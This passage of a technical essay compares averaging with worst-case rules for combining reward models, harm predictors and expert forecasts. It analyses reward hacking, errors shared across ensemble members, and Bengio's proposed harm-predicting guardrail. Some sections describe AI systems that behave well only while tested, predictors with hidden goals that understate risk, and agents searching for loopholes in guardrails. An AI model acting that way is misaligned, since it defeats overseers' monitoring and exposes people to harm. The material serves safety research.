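The first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in language models supported cautious ways of combining scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained five much smaller reward models on its preferences, using the same data but a different *random seed* for each. The seed determines some of a network's starting values and the order in which it receives the data. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement between people. They compared the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

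In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and an ensemble of reward models picked the best. With clean data, ranking answers by the ensemble's mean, lowest score or penalised mean improved on a single reward model by up to about 30%, and none of the three rules overoptimised. With 25% of the preferences reversed, only the mean overoptimised. One member that badly overrates an answer can pull up the mean, but the lowest score stays accurate or too low as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer.

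The other test used the scores to train the language model. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but they eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the answers were noticeably worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and found little benefit from taking the lowest score. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the ensemble's pick above an ordinary answer from the same language model. The ensembles had five members and picked from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses.

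| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Mean of five | Lowest of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

The lowest score performed best only for small models on summaries, where Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may have been a bigger problem. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a minimum is most useful when individual members make large errors of their own, as they may when a quarter of their data is wrong. When they don't, taking the minimum discards information from the other four.

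More recent work has mostly found small differences. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a study of repeated rounds of training, finds that the ways of combining reward models perform similarly and suggests choosing the one that needs the least computing. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) compared six rules for combining five judges on 120 school maths problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum for 13 and the best single judge for 9. However, the test had little chance of showing a difference between the rules, because only 3% of the answers, which a small model wrote, were correct.

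Methods based on each rule continue to appear. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over an ensemble, while *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves why averaging reduces reward hacking.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the rules are limits or approximations of a single formula:

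effective score = −β × log(average of e^(−score/β))

The result approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β nears zero. In between, it is roughly the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between the theories. In decision theory, this is the smooth model of ambiguity aversion with an exponential curve. The curve used for the ten theories has a β of 20, so acting gets an effective value of −11.4, compared with an average of 3.91 and a minimum of −50.

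### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can't protect against an error that all its members make. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes in the language models' answers that went far beyond the human preference data, and found five. About 8% of answers in the dialogue data were formatted as lists, but after training with an ensemble the share rose to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out more of the numbers. All the members gave these changes high scores, so using either the mean or the lowest score could not have prevented them.

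The same can happen with estimates of harm. Suppose ten neural networks learn from the same accident records, which contain no examples of a certain type of accident. They might all estimate a 0.1% chance of harm from an action when the real chance is 60%. The average and the highest estimate are then both 0.1%.

A new random seed doesn't fix gaps or mistakes in the data. For instance, people tended to choose slightly longer summaries, so every reward model could learn that longer is better. Training then pushed the summaries to lengths that the data didn't cover. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

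The members were more diverse when their initial training on general text began from different starting points, but this takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less compute, whose members share most of one network. These members would probably share even more of their errors.

An ensemble is also a much weaker safeguard than the plausible set in the proofs, because it contains only the few models that one training method produced. Other models may fit the data equally well and predict harm, but the training might never produce them.

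Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone. We can write each member's score for an answer as the sum of the answer's true quality, an error that all the members share, and an error of the member's own. If the true quality were one point lower and the shared error one point higher, every score would be the same, and so would the mean, the minimum and any measure of disagreement. Detecting the shared error takes outside information, such as a check of the answer itself.

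More members don't help with it either. If the errors are independent of each other, then for an ensemble of J members,

variance of the mean's error = variance of shared error + (variance of individual errors ÷ J)

If the shared error and the individual errors each have a variance of 1, the error of the average has a variance of 1.2 with five members and 1.01 with a hundred. The members' disagreement depends only on their individual errors, so it can be very small while the shared error is very large.

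Taking the minimum doesn't remove the error that the members share. If their individual errors are normally distributed with a variance of 1, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 points below the mean, which makes it harder for an answer to pass a fixed threshold. But the deduction is about the same for every answer, whether or not the members share an error about it, so it does little to change which answer scores highest.

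Searching through many answers makes errors more damaging, because the search tends to find the ones that the ensemble overrates most. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the ensemble overestimates the chosen one of K answers by an average of at most √(2 ln K) standard deviations of its error, excluding any offset shared by all the answers. This bound is 2.6 standard deviations for 32 answers and 4.3 for 12,500. A guardrail could have the same problem if an agent proposes many actions and the guardrail lets through those whose harm it underestimates. One of the open problems Bengio and colleagues list is how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

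### How many independent opinions?

A standard formula shows how much a shared error reduces the value of an ensemble. If J models have errors of equal variance, and the average correlation between those errors is ρ, then averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent models:

J ÷ (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of three language models from different developers on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so by this formula the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, three people are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

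Models from different families are only slightly more diverse than models from the same family. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studies 17 models that answer questions about images. The average correlation between two models was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, and by a related measure all 17 together were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds higher correlations between more accurate models, so using more accurate models may not solve the problem.

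In some cases, averaging barely reduces the bias. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests models on rough numerical estimates. If their biases had been independent, averaging across models would have reduced the bias by a factor of 2.8 to 3.9, depending on the data set. The actual factor was between 1.0 and 1.65.

Voting can do worse than relying on one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

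That last figure suggests a possible advantage of a worst-case rule. If each question had been whether an action was harmful, and the models had done as well, at least one model would have identified the harm in all but about 1.6% of the harmful cases. But the rule would also have blocked every harmless action that any of the 15 models wrongly classified as harmful, and with so many models that could happen often.

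A worst-case rule misses a harm only when every model underestimates it, whereas an average becomes less accurate whenever many models make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab cite a result by Josef Chen that the correlation between pairs of models can't determine how often all of them fail together. Anyone planning to use a worst-case rule should therefore measure joint failures directly rather than infer them from pairwise correlation.

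### When no member is right

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tests an ensemble of four judges, each from a different model family. One judge was the model being trained, and the reward was the average of the four scores. The trained model's accuracy on school maths problems rose at first, then fell while the average score kept rising. Taking the lowest score instead would have helped only if at least one judge had marked down the wrong answers.

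The researchers could see the decline because maths problems have an answer key, which most questions about harm lack. Afrin and Shihab tried measuring quality with two reward models from outside the ensemble. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the result on open-ended prompts could depend on which model the researchers chose.

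*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes reward hacking as decision-making under model misspecification, the case that the main proofs for the worst-case bound exclude. Experiments with reward models test one version of this case. Coste and colleagues treated a 7-billion-parameter model as the truth and trained an ensemble of much smaller models on its preferences. The small models probably couldn't reproduce it exactly, but their training data contained a lot of evidence about it. We can therefore infer little from success in that test about a type of harm that has left no evidence.

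Removing the true list from the 1,024 theories would make the exploding bandit a stricter test. The result would depend on which lists remained. Even a list that differs from the true one by a single feature could put an arm's chance of exploding at 13% when it is really 45%, and a player who avoided that arm would get little evidence of the mistake. Experimenters can measure the effect of leaving out a theory only if someone has thought of it.

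## Proposed AI guardrails that predict harm

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have described several versions of a guardrail that predicts harm. In the early 2024 version, any plausible theory could veto an action. By July 2026, the guardrail relied on the average prediction, in which each theory counts only in proportion to its weight.

### From a veto to an average

In February 2024, Bengio proposed that an AI system should search for a plausible theory under which an action would cause major harm, such as people's deaths, and reject the action if it finds one. He compares this to how a frightening but plausible thought can make a person hesitate and look for a safer path.

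The test he gives for the search is weaker than the rule. It checks whether any theory's posterior multiplied by its harm probability is above a threshold. In the ten-theory example, this product is 6% for the dissenter. The average prediction is the sum of these products over all the theories, so it is at least as large as any one of them. The test can therefore block an action that the average would allow only if the test's threshold is lower.

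In his August 2024 post, Bengio called for an upper bound on the true probability of harm, calculated for each action while the system runs. He argued that testing a system in advance isn't enough, because tests are spot checks and an AI system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The bound is the probability of harm under a cautious but plausible theory, without multiplying by that theory's weight. This is the version with the proofs, and it allows one plausible theory that predicts harm to block an action even if other theories predict little harm.

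In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories, and another would use them to estimate probabilities. In the short term, they planned to train an existing language model to generate hypotheses and estimate bounds on worst-case scenarios. The full Scientist AI would instead use the posterior over theories to estimate the probability of harm, and withhold an answer if the estimate was above a threshold. They said a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI system it guards, or that system might get around it.

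LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, released a formal safety case for this design in July 2026. In it, Bengio and colleagues still use the average, but they compare the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it.

The table applies each proposal to the ten-theory example, first with the dissenter's original weight and then with a weight of 1 in 1,000. The last row assumes a 0.1% chance of harm if the system withholds the answer.

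| Proposal | What the guardrail compares with a threshold | Dissenter's weight 10% | Dissenter's weight 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, February 2024 | Largest posterior × harm probability | 6% | 0.06% |
| Bengio, August 2024 | Highest harm probability in the plausible set | 60% | 60%, or 0.1% if the cutoff excludes the dissenter |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2025, long-term version | Average prediction | 6.09% | 0.16% |
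| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Rise in the log-odds of the average prediction | 4.2 | 0.5 |

### The 2026 rule

The 2026 design uses a *predictor*, a neural network that learns to approximate the plausibility-weighted average for statements in ordinary language. A separate program decides whether to release each answer:

1. It asks the predictor how probable a specified harmful event is if it releases the answer.
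2. It asks how probable the same event is if it withholds the answer.
3. It converts both probabilities to log-odds and subtracts the second from the first, counting a negative result as zero.
4. If the difference is equal to or above a set margin, it withholds the answer. Otherwise it releases it.

(Releasing a prediction can change what it predicts, as when a price forecast moves the market. The program therefore first looks for an answer that the predictor would still give after taking the effect of releasing it into account.)

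Suppose the chance of harm under each of the nine benign theories is 0.1%, whether or not the program releases an answer. Under the dissenting theory, it is also 0.1% if the program withholds the answer, but 60% if the program releases it. With equal weights, the average is 0.1% for withholding and 6.09% for releasing. In log-odds, these are −6.91 and −2.74, so releasing raises the log-odds by about 4.2. If the dissenting theory's weight is 1 in 1,000, the average for releasing is 0.16%, and the log-odds rise by about 0.5.

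The rule averages the probabilities and then converts the result to log-odds. Logarithmic pooling would make the first rise only 0.7. The rule never takes a maximum over theories, so the margin determines which minorities can block an answer.

| Margin | Increase in the odds of harm that triggers withholding | Smallest weight at which the dissenter blocks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 0.11% |
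| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.29% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 1.1% |
| 3 | 20 times | 3.1% |
| 4 | 55 times | 8.5% |
| 5 | 148 times | 21% |

Bengio and colleagues say the margin should be conservative enough to allow for errors in the estimates, but they don't recommend a number. In this example, a margin of 4.7 would be equivalent to the 10% refusal threshold from earlier sections. A far stricter margin of 1 would let a dissenter with a weight of 1 in 300 block the answer.

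But the same margin is less strict when harm is already more likely. Suppose all the theories give a 5% chance of harm if the program withholds the answer, and the original dissenter again predicts 60% if the program releases it. The average rises from 5% to 10.5%, or only 0.8 in log-odds. A margin of 1 would now allow the answer, although the probability of harm increases by nearly as many percentage points as before. The rule therefore compares an average with a threshold that depends on the baseline risk, which gives a minority more influence when harm would otherwise be rare.

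Comparing the probability of harm with and without the answer has an advantage over an absolute limit. If the dissenting theory gives a 60% chance of harm either way, the increase is zero and the program can release the answer. A worst-case limit on the total probability, if set below 60%, would block every answer, including those that add no risk.

The calculation can also miss harms predicted only by theories with very little weight. Log-odds become infinite at a probability of zero, so Bengio and colleagues treat any probability below a small limit as equal to that limit. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, a disaster that was certain under a theory with a weight of 1 in 2,000 and impossible under every other theory would produce a calculated rise of zero.

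### What the safety case leaves open

The main theorem in the safety case addresses a different danger. Training might produce a predictor with a hidden goal, which would underestimate risks in order to bring about a particular outcome. Bengio and colleagues argue this is unlikely because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, and because serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors.

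Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each, making 10,000 errors. If 1% of possible predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. They call the figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. The errors may not be independent, because one false belief about what harms people could cause all of them, much as the reward models in an ensemble can share a mistake.

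The theorem instead multiplies two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones that fit the training target about equally well. The second is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect the product to be small but acknowledge that nobody can calculate either quantity directly in practice. They suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones. This search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, by finding many of them, but could not prove it.

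The minority problem can arise even when the predictor has no hidden goal. Suppose the predictor calculates the average perfectly, the margin is 1, and the dissenting theory is correct but has a weight of 0.1%. The calculated rise in log-odds is 0.5, so the program releases the answer, although the true rise is 7.3. This predictor doesn't count as dangerous under the safety case's definition, which uses the averaged posterior to measure how much harm a predictor causes. More computing power wouldn't help, because it would bring the predictor closer to a posterior in which the correct theory still has a weight of 0.1%.

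Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit, treating it as a separate question whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. They respond to worries about uncertain hazards by arguing that an honest posterior represents the uncertainty and the guardrail takes it into account. However, the guardrail accounts for a hazard only in proportion to the weight of the theories that predict it. If those theories have too little weight to reach the margin, the guardrail allows the harm even when it works as designed.

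In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the safety case, research director Iulian Serban calls the Scientist AI the "ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced AI systems. The announcement also explains that the argument rests on assumptions and doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes. If a guardrail makes one such mistake about an action nobody has tried before, that could be enough to cause a disaster.

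The safety case by Bengio and colleagues also depends on the assumption that a system guarded by the exact posterior would add no more than an acceptable amount of risk over all its answers. They point out that applying the rule to each answer doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the program releases 100 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of the same harm by 0.05. Every answer passes, but if the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 5, which raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 13%. One solution would be to divide a total risk budget among the program's answers, but Bengio and colleagues leave the details to future work.

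A predictor's answers might also fail to reflect information it has about a hazard. To reduce this risk, a second component, the *Explainer*, proposes intermediate statements in ordinary language. The predictor estimates the probability that each statement is true and uses these probabilities in its final estimate. Bengio and colleagues expect this to expose hazards that can be put into words, but concede that it might miss others.

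A worst-case version of the 2026 rule is possible in principle. The program would calculate the rise under each plausible theory and use the highest, which is 7.3 in the example whatever the dissenter's weight. The predictor can estimate how probable the harm would be if a particular hypothesis were true, but the program would still have to find the right hypothesis.

### Why a worst case is hard to compute

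Because exact posteriors are infeasible to compute for realistic theories, Bengio and colleagues suggest *amortised inference*, in which a neural network does most of the computation during training and can then estimate posteriors quickly. They warn that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

Suppose the dissenting theory has a weight of 0.5% and the guardrail draws 100 theories at random according to their weights. There is a 61% chance that it never draws the dissenting theory. It would then estimate the average at 0.1% instead of 0.4%, and the worst case at 0.1% instead of 60%. Missing the theory changes the average much less than the worst case, but it affects the log-odds rule more than the percentages suggest, because the calculated rise falls from 1.4 to zero. The guardrail would need about 600 draws to have a 95% chance of drawing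 the dissenting theory at least once.

Bengio proposes a more efficient search, which involves supposing that the harm has happened and looking for the theory that would best explain it. In the same example, this raises each draw's chance of finding the dissenting theory from 0.5% to 75%. Bengio and colleagues also suggest sampling methods that concentrate on the highest-scoring theories. Still, failing to find a theory that predicts harm doesn't prove that none exists. Bengio would prefer a mathematical proof that no plausible theory exceeds the limit, an approach that his collaborator David Dalrymple planned to explore.

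These searches work only if the neural network recognises the dangerous theory as plausible. Bengio considers missing a plausible theory the serious danger, because including some false ones would mostly make the guardrail too cautious. Drawing more theories from the same network is unlikely to reveal the omission, because the network almost never produces a theory that it wrongly considers implausible.

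His main remedies are to use a second, more adventurous generator of theories and to make sure the system considers the theories humans have already published. If that worked, the system would miss only theories that humans had missed too. He also expects published theories to get higher priors, because the system can describe them briefly by citing a paper or an encyclopedia entry. This would help with known hazards, but a new theory about a hazard nobody has described would start with a lower prior.

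#### Theories too large to state in full

A complete theory of the world would be far too large to search through while a system is running. Bengio and colleagues hope to use partial theories instead, like the cautious stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. For example, a doctor worried about combining two drugs needs a theory of how they interact in the body, but not a theory of the economy.

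Partial theories might also help keep a minority view from being dropped when its weight is split among variants. After the new observation in the ten-theory example, a partial theory that describes only what the dissenter's variants share would keep the full 2.7% weight and pass the 1% cutoff.

However, a partial theory doesn't settle everything that affects the harm. Its harm probability is an average over all the complete theories that fit it, so a vague partial theory can dilute a minority theory's high harm probability before the maximum is taken. If the partial theory is so vague that it also fits the nine benign theories, its harm probability is the overall average of 1.72%. The existing proofs cover only complete theories, and bounds for partial ones remain an open problem.

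#### Harm in ordinary language

The calculations also need a definition of harm. Bengio prefers to describe harm in ordinary language, perhaps through a democratic process or using a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The system would then give a probability to each plausible interpretation of the description. He doesn't want people to label thousands of examples as harmful or harmless instead, because a system could fit the examples too closely without learning what people mean.

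The choice between averages and worst cases also arises when the meaning of a word or phrase is uncertain. Suppose "serious injury" has a 95% chance of meaning only physical injury and a 5% chance of including psychological injury. If an answer has a 0.1% chance of causing harm on the first reading and a 30% chance on the second, the weighted average is 1.6% and the worst case is 30%. A worst-case rule would protect people who hold a minority view of harm, but it would allow only actions that are acceptable under every plausible reading, and there may be few of those.

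In the 2026 safety case, designers choose the harmful event, and the predictor can account for several interpretations of their description. Bengio and colleagues don't try to settle which event they should choose. They add that finding a definition in which a powerful system couldn't find loopholes would arguably solve the whole problem of making AI systems do what people want.

#### Errors in the estimate

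A neural network's estimate of the posterior will also contain errors. Bengio and colleagues show that serious overconfidence becomes rare with enough training, if the predictor converges on the posterior for the questions people ask in practice. For example, it will rarely estimate the chance of harm at below 1% when the posterior probability is above 2%.

Rare errors could still matter if an AI agent searches for loopholes, because its questions might then be very different from those the predictor answers reliably. The safety case doesn't cover questions designed to mislead the predictor, and it recommends larger safety margins and more withholding when errors could be large. A worst-case rule would have the same problem, because the agent could look for actions that are dangerous only according to theories the network has missed.

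### When withholding is not the safe choice

The 2026 rule handles some cases of harmful inaction better than a fixed refusal threshold. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of dying if the program withholds medical advice and a 12% chance if it gives the advice. A guardrail with a 10% threshold would block the advice. The 2026 rule would allow it because the advice lowers the log-odds of death.

Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative option, and say that settings where it isn't need a separate analysis. If the chance of a disaster is already 50% when the program withholds its answer, a margin of 1 would allow answers that raise it to about 73%. The safety case also compares the whole deployment with a system that never answers, so a very dangerous system could pass if never answering would be nearly as bad.

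The rule also applies only to the harmful event that the designers chose. If that event is a cyberattack, the program might withhold instructions for repairing a hospital's computers because attackers could use the instructions too. The calculation wouldn't include the harm to patients if the computers stay broken.

Actions by an AI agent are harder to withhold safely than answers. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new server may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail for agents needs a conservative default action for when the proposed action looks too risky. In the hospital example, the default might be to restore the old server before stopping, and someone would have to prepare for that before the move began.

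## Do estimated weights beat equal weights? Forecasts, experts and climate models

Plausibility weighting only helps if somebody can estimate the weights. In the ten-theory example, the analyst knew exactly how probable each observation was under each theory. People who combine real forecasts have to judge each source by its record, which is often short. Researchers have compared weights estimated this way with equal weights for economic forecasts and expert judgements. Climate scientists have argued for years over whether to give every model equal weight.

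### The forecast combination puzzle

Combining forecasts usually works better than relying on one. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea to 1906, when Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses of an ox's weight was remarkably close to the truth. In 1969, Bates and Granger worked out how to improve on an equal average by giving more accurate forecasts more weight. If the forecasts are unbiased, the combined error has the lowest variance when

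weights = Σ⁻¹1 ÷ (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the forecasts' errors, and 1 is a column of ones. If the errors are uncorrelated, each forecast's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its error variance.

In theory these weights can't do worse than equal ones, but in practice they often do. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), they found that the best weights often responded little or not at all to the data. Simple methods also did well in the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, where an equal average came third for yearly data and the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts.

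The usual explanation is that better weights gain little, while errors in estimating them can cost more. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have uncorrelated errors, with variances of 1 and 1.5. If the more accurate forecast has a weight of w,

variance of the combined error = w² + 1.5 × (1 − w)²

The best w is 0.6, which gives a variance of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, so even perfect knowledge of the two variances would reduce the combined variance by only 4%. If the forecaster has to estimate the variances from ten past errors of each forecast, the estimated w will often be far from 0.6. With normally distributed errors, the combined variance is then about 0.65 on average, which is worse than with equal weights. The estimated weights do as well as equal weights only after a little more than 20 past forecasts. Combining more forecasts makes the estimation harder, because ten forecasts have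 55 variances and covariances.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes research in which estimated weights were often further from the true optimum than equal weights were. *The Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2014) shows that estimating the weights can also bias the combined forecast, even if every individual forecast is unbiased.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disputes the usual explanation. It shows that in large samples, estimating the weights adds almost nothing to the variability of the measured difference in accuracy. The example suggests why, since an error in w near the best weight raises the variance by only 2.5 times the square of that error. An error of 0.01 therefore adds 0.00025. Noise in the forecasting models, however, can hide even large differences between two sets of weights, so that standard tests can't show which set is better. The two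 explanations conflict less than they seem to, because errors in estimating the weights matter most when the record is short.

Estimated weights also do badly when conditions change, because they may favour forecasts that suited the old ones. Results can be mixed even within one epidemic. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) combined computer models and human judgement to predict COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States. For cases, weights based on past performance did about as well as equal weights. For deaths, they improved the combined computer forecasts but made the combined human forecasts worse. A different way of filling in missing forecasts reversed both effects.

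A compromise is to use past performance only to decide which forecasts to include. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which dropping the worst forecasts improved accuracy. One method removes any model that does worse than a simple benchmark, then screens out pairs of models whose errors are highly correlated. Forecasters can then give the remaining models equal weight. This is similar to averaging over a plausible set instead of taking the maximum over it.

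The success of equal weights in forecasting doesn't mean they are right for rival theories of harm. If one economist predicts growth of 1% and another predicts 3%, the truth may well be about 2%, and averaging cancels much of their error. Only one of the rival theories of harm is true, so their errors don't cancel like this. The forecasting results are still a reason to be wary of weights estimated from short records, whatever the weights are for.

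### Cooke's classical model

Estimated weights have a better record in expert judgement. Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed the *classical model* for questions where data are scarce, such as nuclear safety or volcanic hazards. Experts first answer calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will learn later. Their weights depend on how well they do on these calibration questions.

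For each quantity, an expert usually gives a low value, a median and a high value. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the low value and a 5% chance of being above the high one. The three numbers define four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula that compares these shares with the actual ones:

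T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

N is the number of questions, s is the actual share of true values in a bin, p is the expected share, and the sum runs over the four bins. The *calibration score* is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this high, assuming the questions are independent.

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For Expert A, the four bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 true values, so T is 0.89 and the calibration score is 0.83. For Expert B, they contain 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six true values are outside B's 90% ranges, when only one should be. B's T is 15 and the calibration score is 0.0018, so A's score is about 460 times as high.

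The analyst then multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The information score varies much less, so even if B's were twice A's, A would still have about 230 times B's weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the calibration questions, and averages the remaining experts' probability distributions using their weights.

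Most experts do badly on this test. Calleo recalculated the scores of 453 experts from 45 published studies and found that 75% were below 0.05. If all the experts were perfectly calibrated and the questions independent, only about 5% would score that low.

#### Comparisons with equal weights

Researchers usually have to test the weights on the calibration questions. Testing them on the quantities the experts were hired to estimate would be more direct, but as Colson and Cooke (2017) point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, researchers can rarely observe those quantities, which is why they needed experts.

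Early comparisons used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this favours Cooke's method, especially since the test uses the same scoring formula. Later comparisons set some questions aside for testing. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time, set the weights using the others, and used those weights to predict the missing answer. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts.

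| Comparison | Questions used for testing | Studies in which performance weights beat equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke and Goossens, 2008 | Same as for weighting | 44 of 45 |
| Colson and Cooke | Same as for weighting | 32 of 33 |
| Clemen, 2008 | One left out at a time | 9 of 14 |
| Colson and Cooke | 20% kept back | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% kept back | 42 of 49 |

Clemen's result was not statistically significant. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same method on more studies. They found a significant advantage for performance weights in a sample of 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the sample to 40.

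Cooke argues that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In his example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, weights based on likelihood are equal, and the combined forecast is 50%. But if the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert has four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives tails only 32%. Leaving out a head gives heads only 32%, so the method gives 32% to every result it has to predict. Over ten tosses, this makes the likelihood about a hundred times lower than with equal weights.

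The example is correct, but it depends on the tosses being evenly split. If each prediction is scored separately, leaving out one toss at a time gives a fair estimate, averaged over all the sequences a coin could produce, of how well weights based on nine tosses predict a tenth. The classical model scores a whole set of predictions together, so this defence doesn't fully apply to it. Cooke's objection is a good reason to prefer larger test sets, but not to dismiss Clemen's finding.

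Colson and Cooke also question Lin and Cheng's computer code. They report that Lin and Cheng's figures differ widely from those published for the same studies, and that Lin and Cheng don't say whether they checked their code against the standard software. Colson and Cooke's own code came from an earlier study led by Justin Eggstaff, and they corrected some errors that checks against that software had revealed. Independent replication would help, because Cooke co-authored both of the larger comparisons.

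#### What performance weights improve

Performance weights do better mainly because they produce narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, they averaged an accuracy score of 0.43 on the questions kept back, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss, more than offset by the extra information, since doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. That may be a good trade for someone planning a budget, but it is less attractive to someone worried about disasters, for whom the main danger is a true value outside the range.

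The tests on 20% of the questions are also very small. With ten calibration questions, eight are used to set the weights and only two to test them. Averaging over all 45 possible splits makes the result more stable but adds no questions.

Asking experts for full distributions improves estimates more than weighting those distributions by performance. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200 with either equal or performance weights. Across all the studies, averaging medians typically produced errors 1.46 times those from an equally weighted combination of distributions, and 1.65 times those from a performance-weighted one. So errors with equal weights were only about 1.13 times those with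 performance weights.

In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) finds that experts' single-number forecasts have so many extreme errors that averages of those errors may never converge. Adding experts can then make the average forecast worse, but adding experts who give probability distributions helps.

Performance weights probably do better here than in economic forecasting because experts differ so much. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's, so even a rough estimate can identify very poor performers. These differences don't seem to be luck. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among each panel's members, which should make no difference if the members are equally good. They could reject the hypothesis that members are equally good with great confidence.

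#### How much ten questions can show

A few questions may be enough to identify very poor experts but not to rank the others. As *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* reports, Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, while many studies use about ten questions.

The questions may also provide less evidence if their answers are related. If eight questions are about terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year, one global surge could make a well-calibrated expert wrong about all of them. In simulations by Calleo, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 when the questions were related. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions provided only about as much evidence as 11 to 13 independent ones, although these estimates depend on assumptions about how the questions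 are related.

Calleo's simulations also suggest that the cutoff does more harm than good. In them, eight experts answered 20 calibration questions and then predicted 40 new quantities. With no cutoff, performance weights reduced the average forecasting error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the optimised cutoff, almost all the weight went to one or two experts, and there was little or no improvement. Correcting the scores for related questions made the calibration test fairer but didn't improve the forecasts. Weights can therefore be useful in an average without measuring plausibility accurately, but a rule that depends on whether a theory's posterior is above 1% needs accurate measures.

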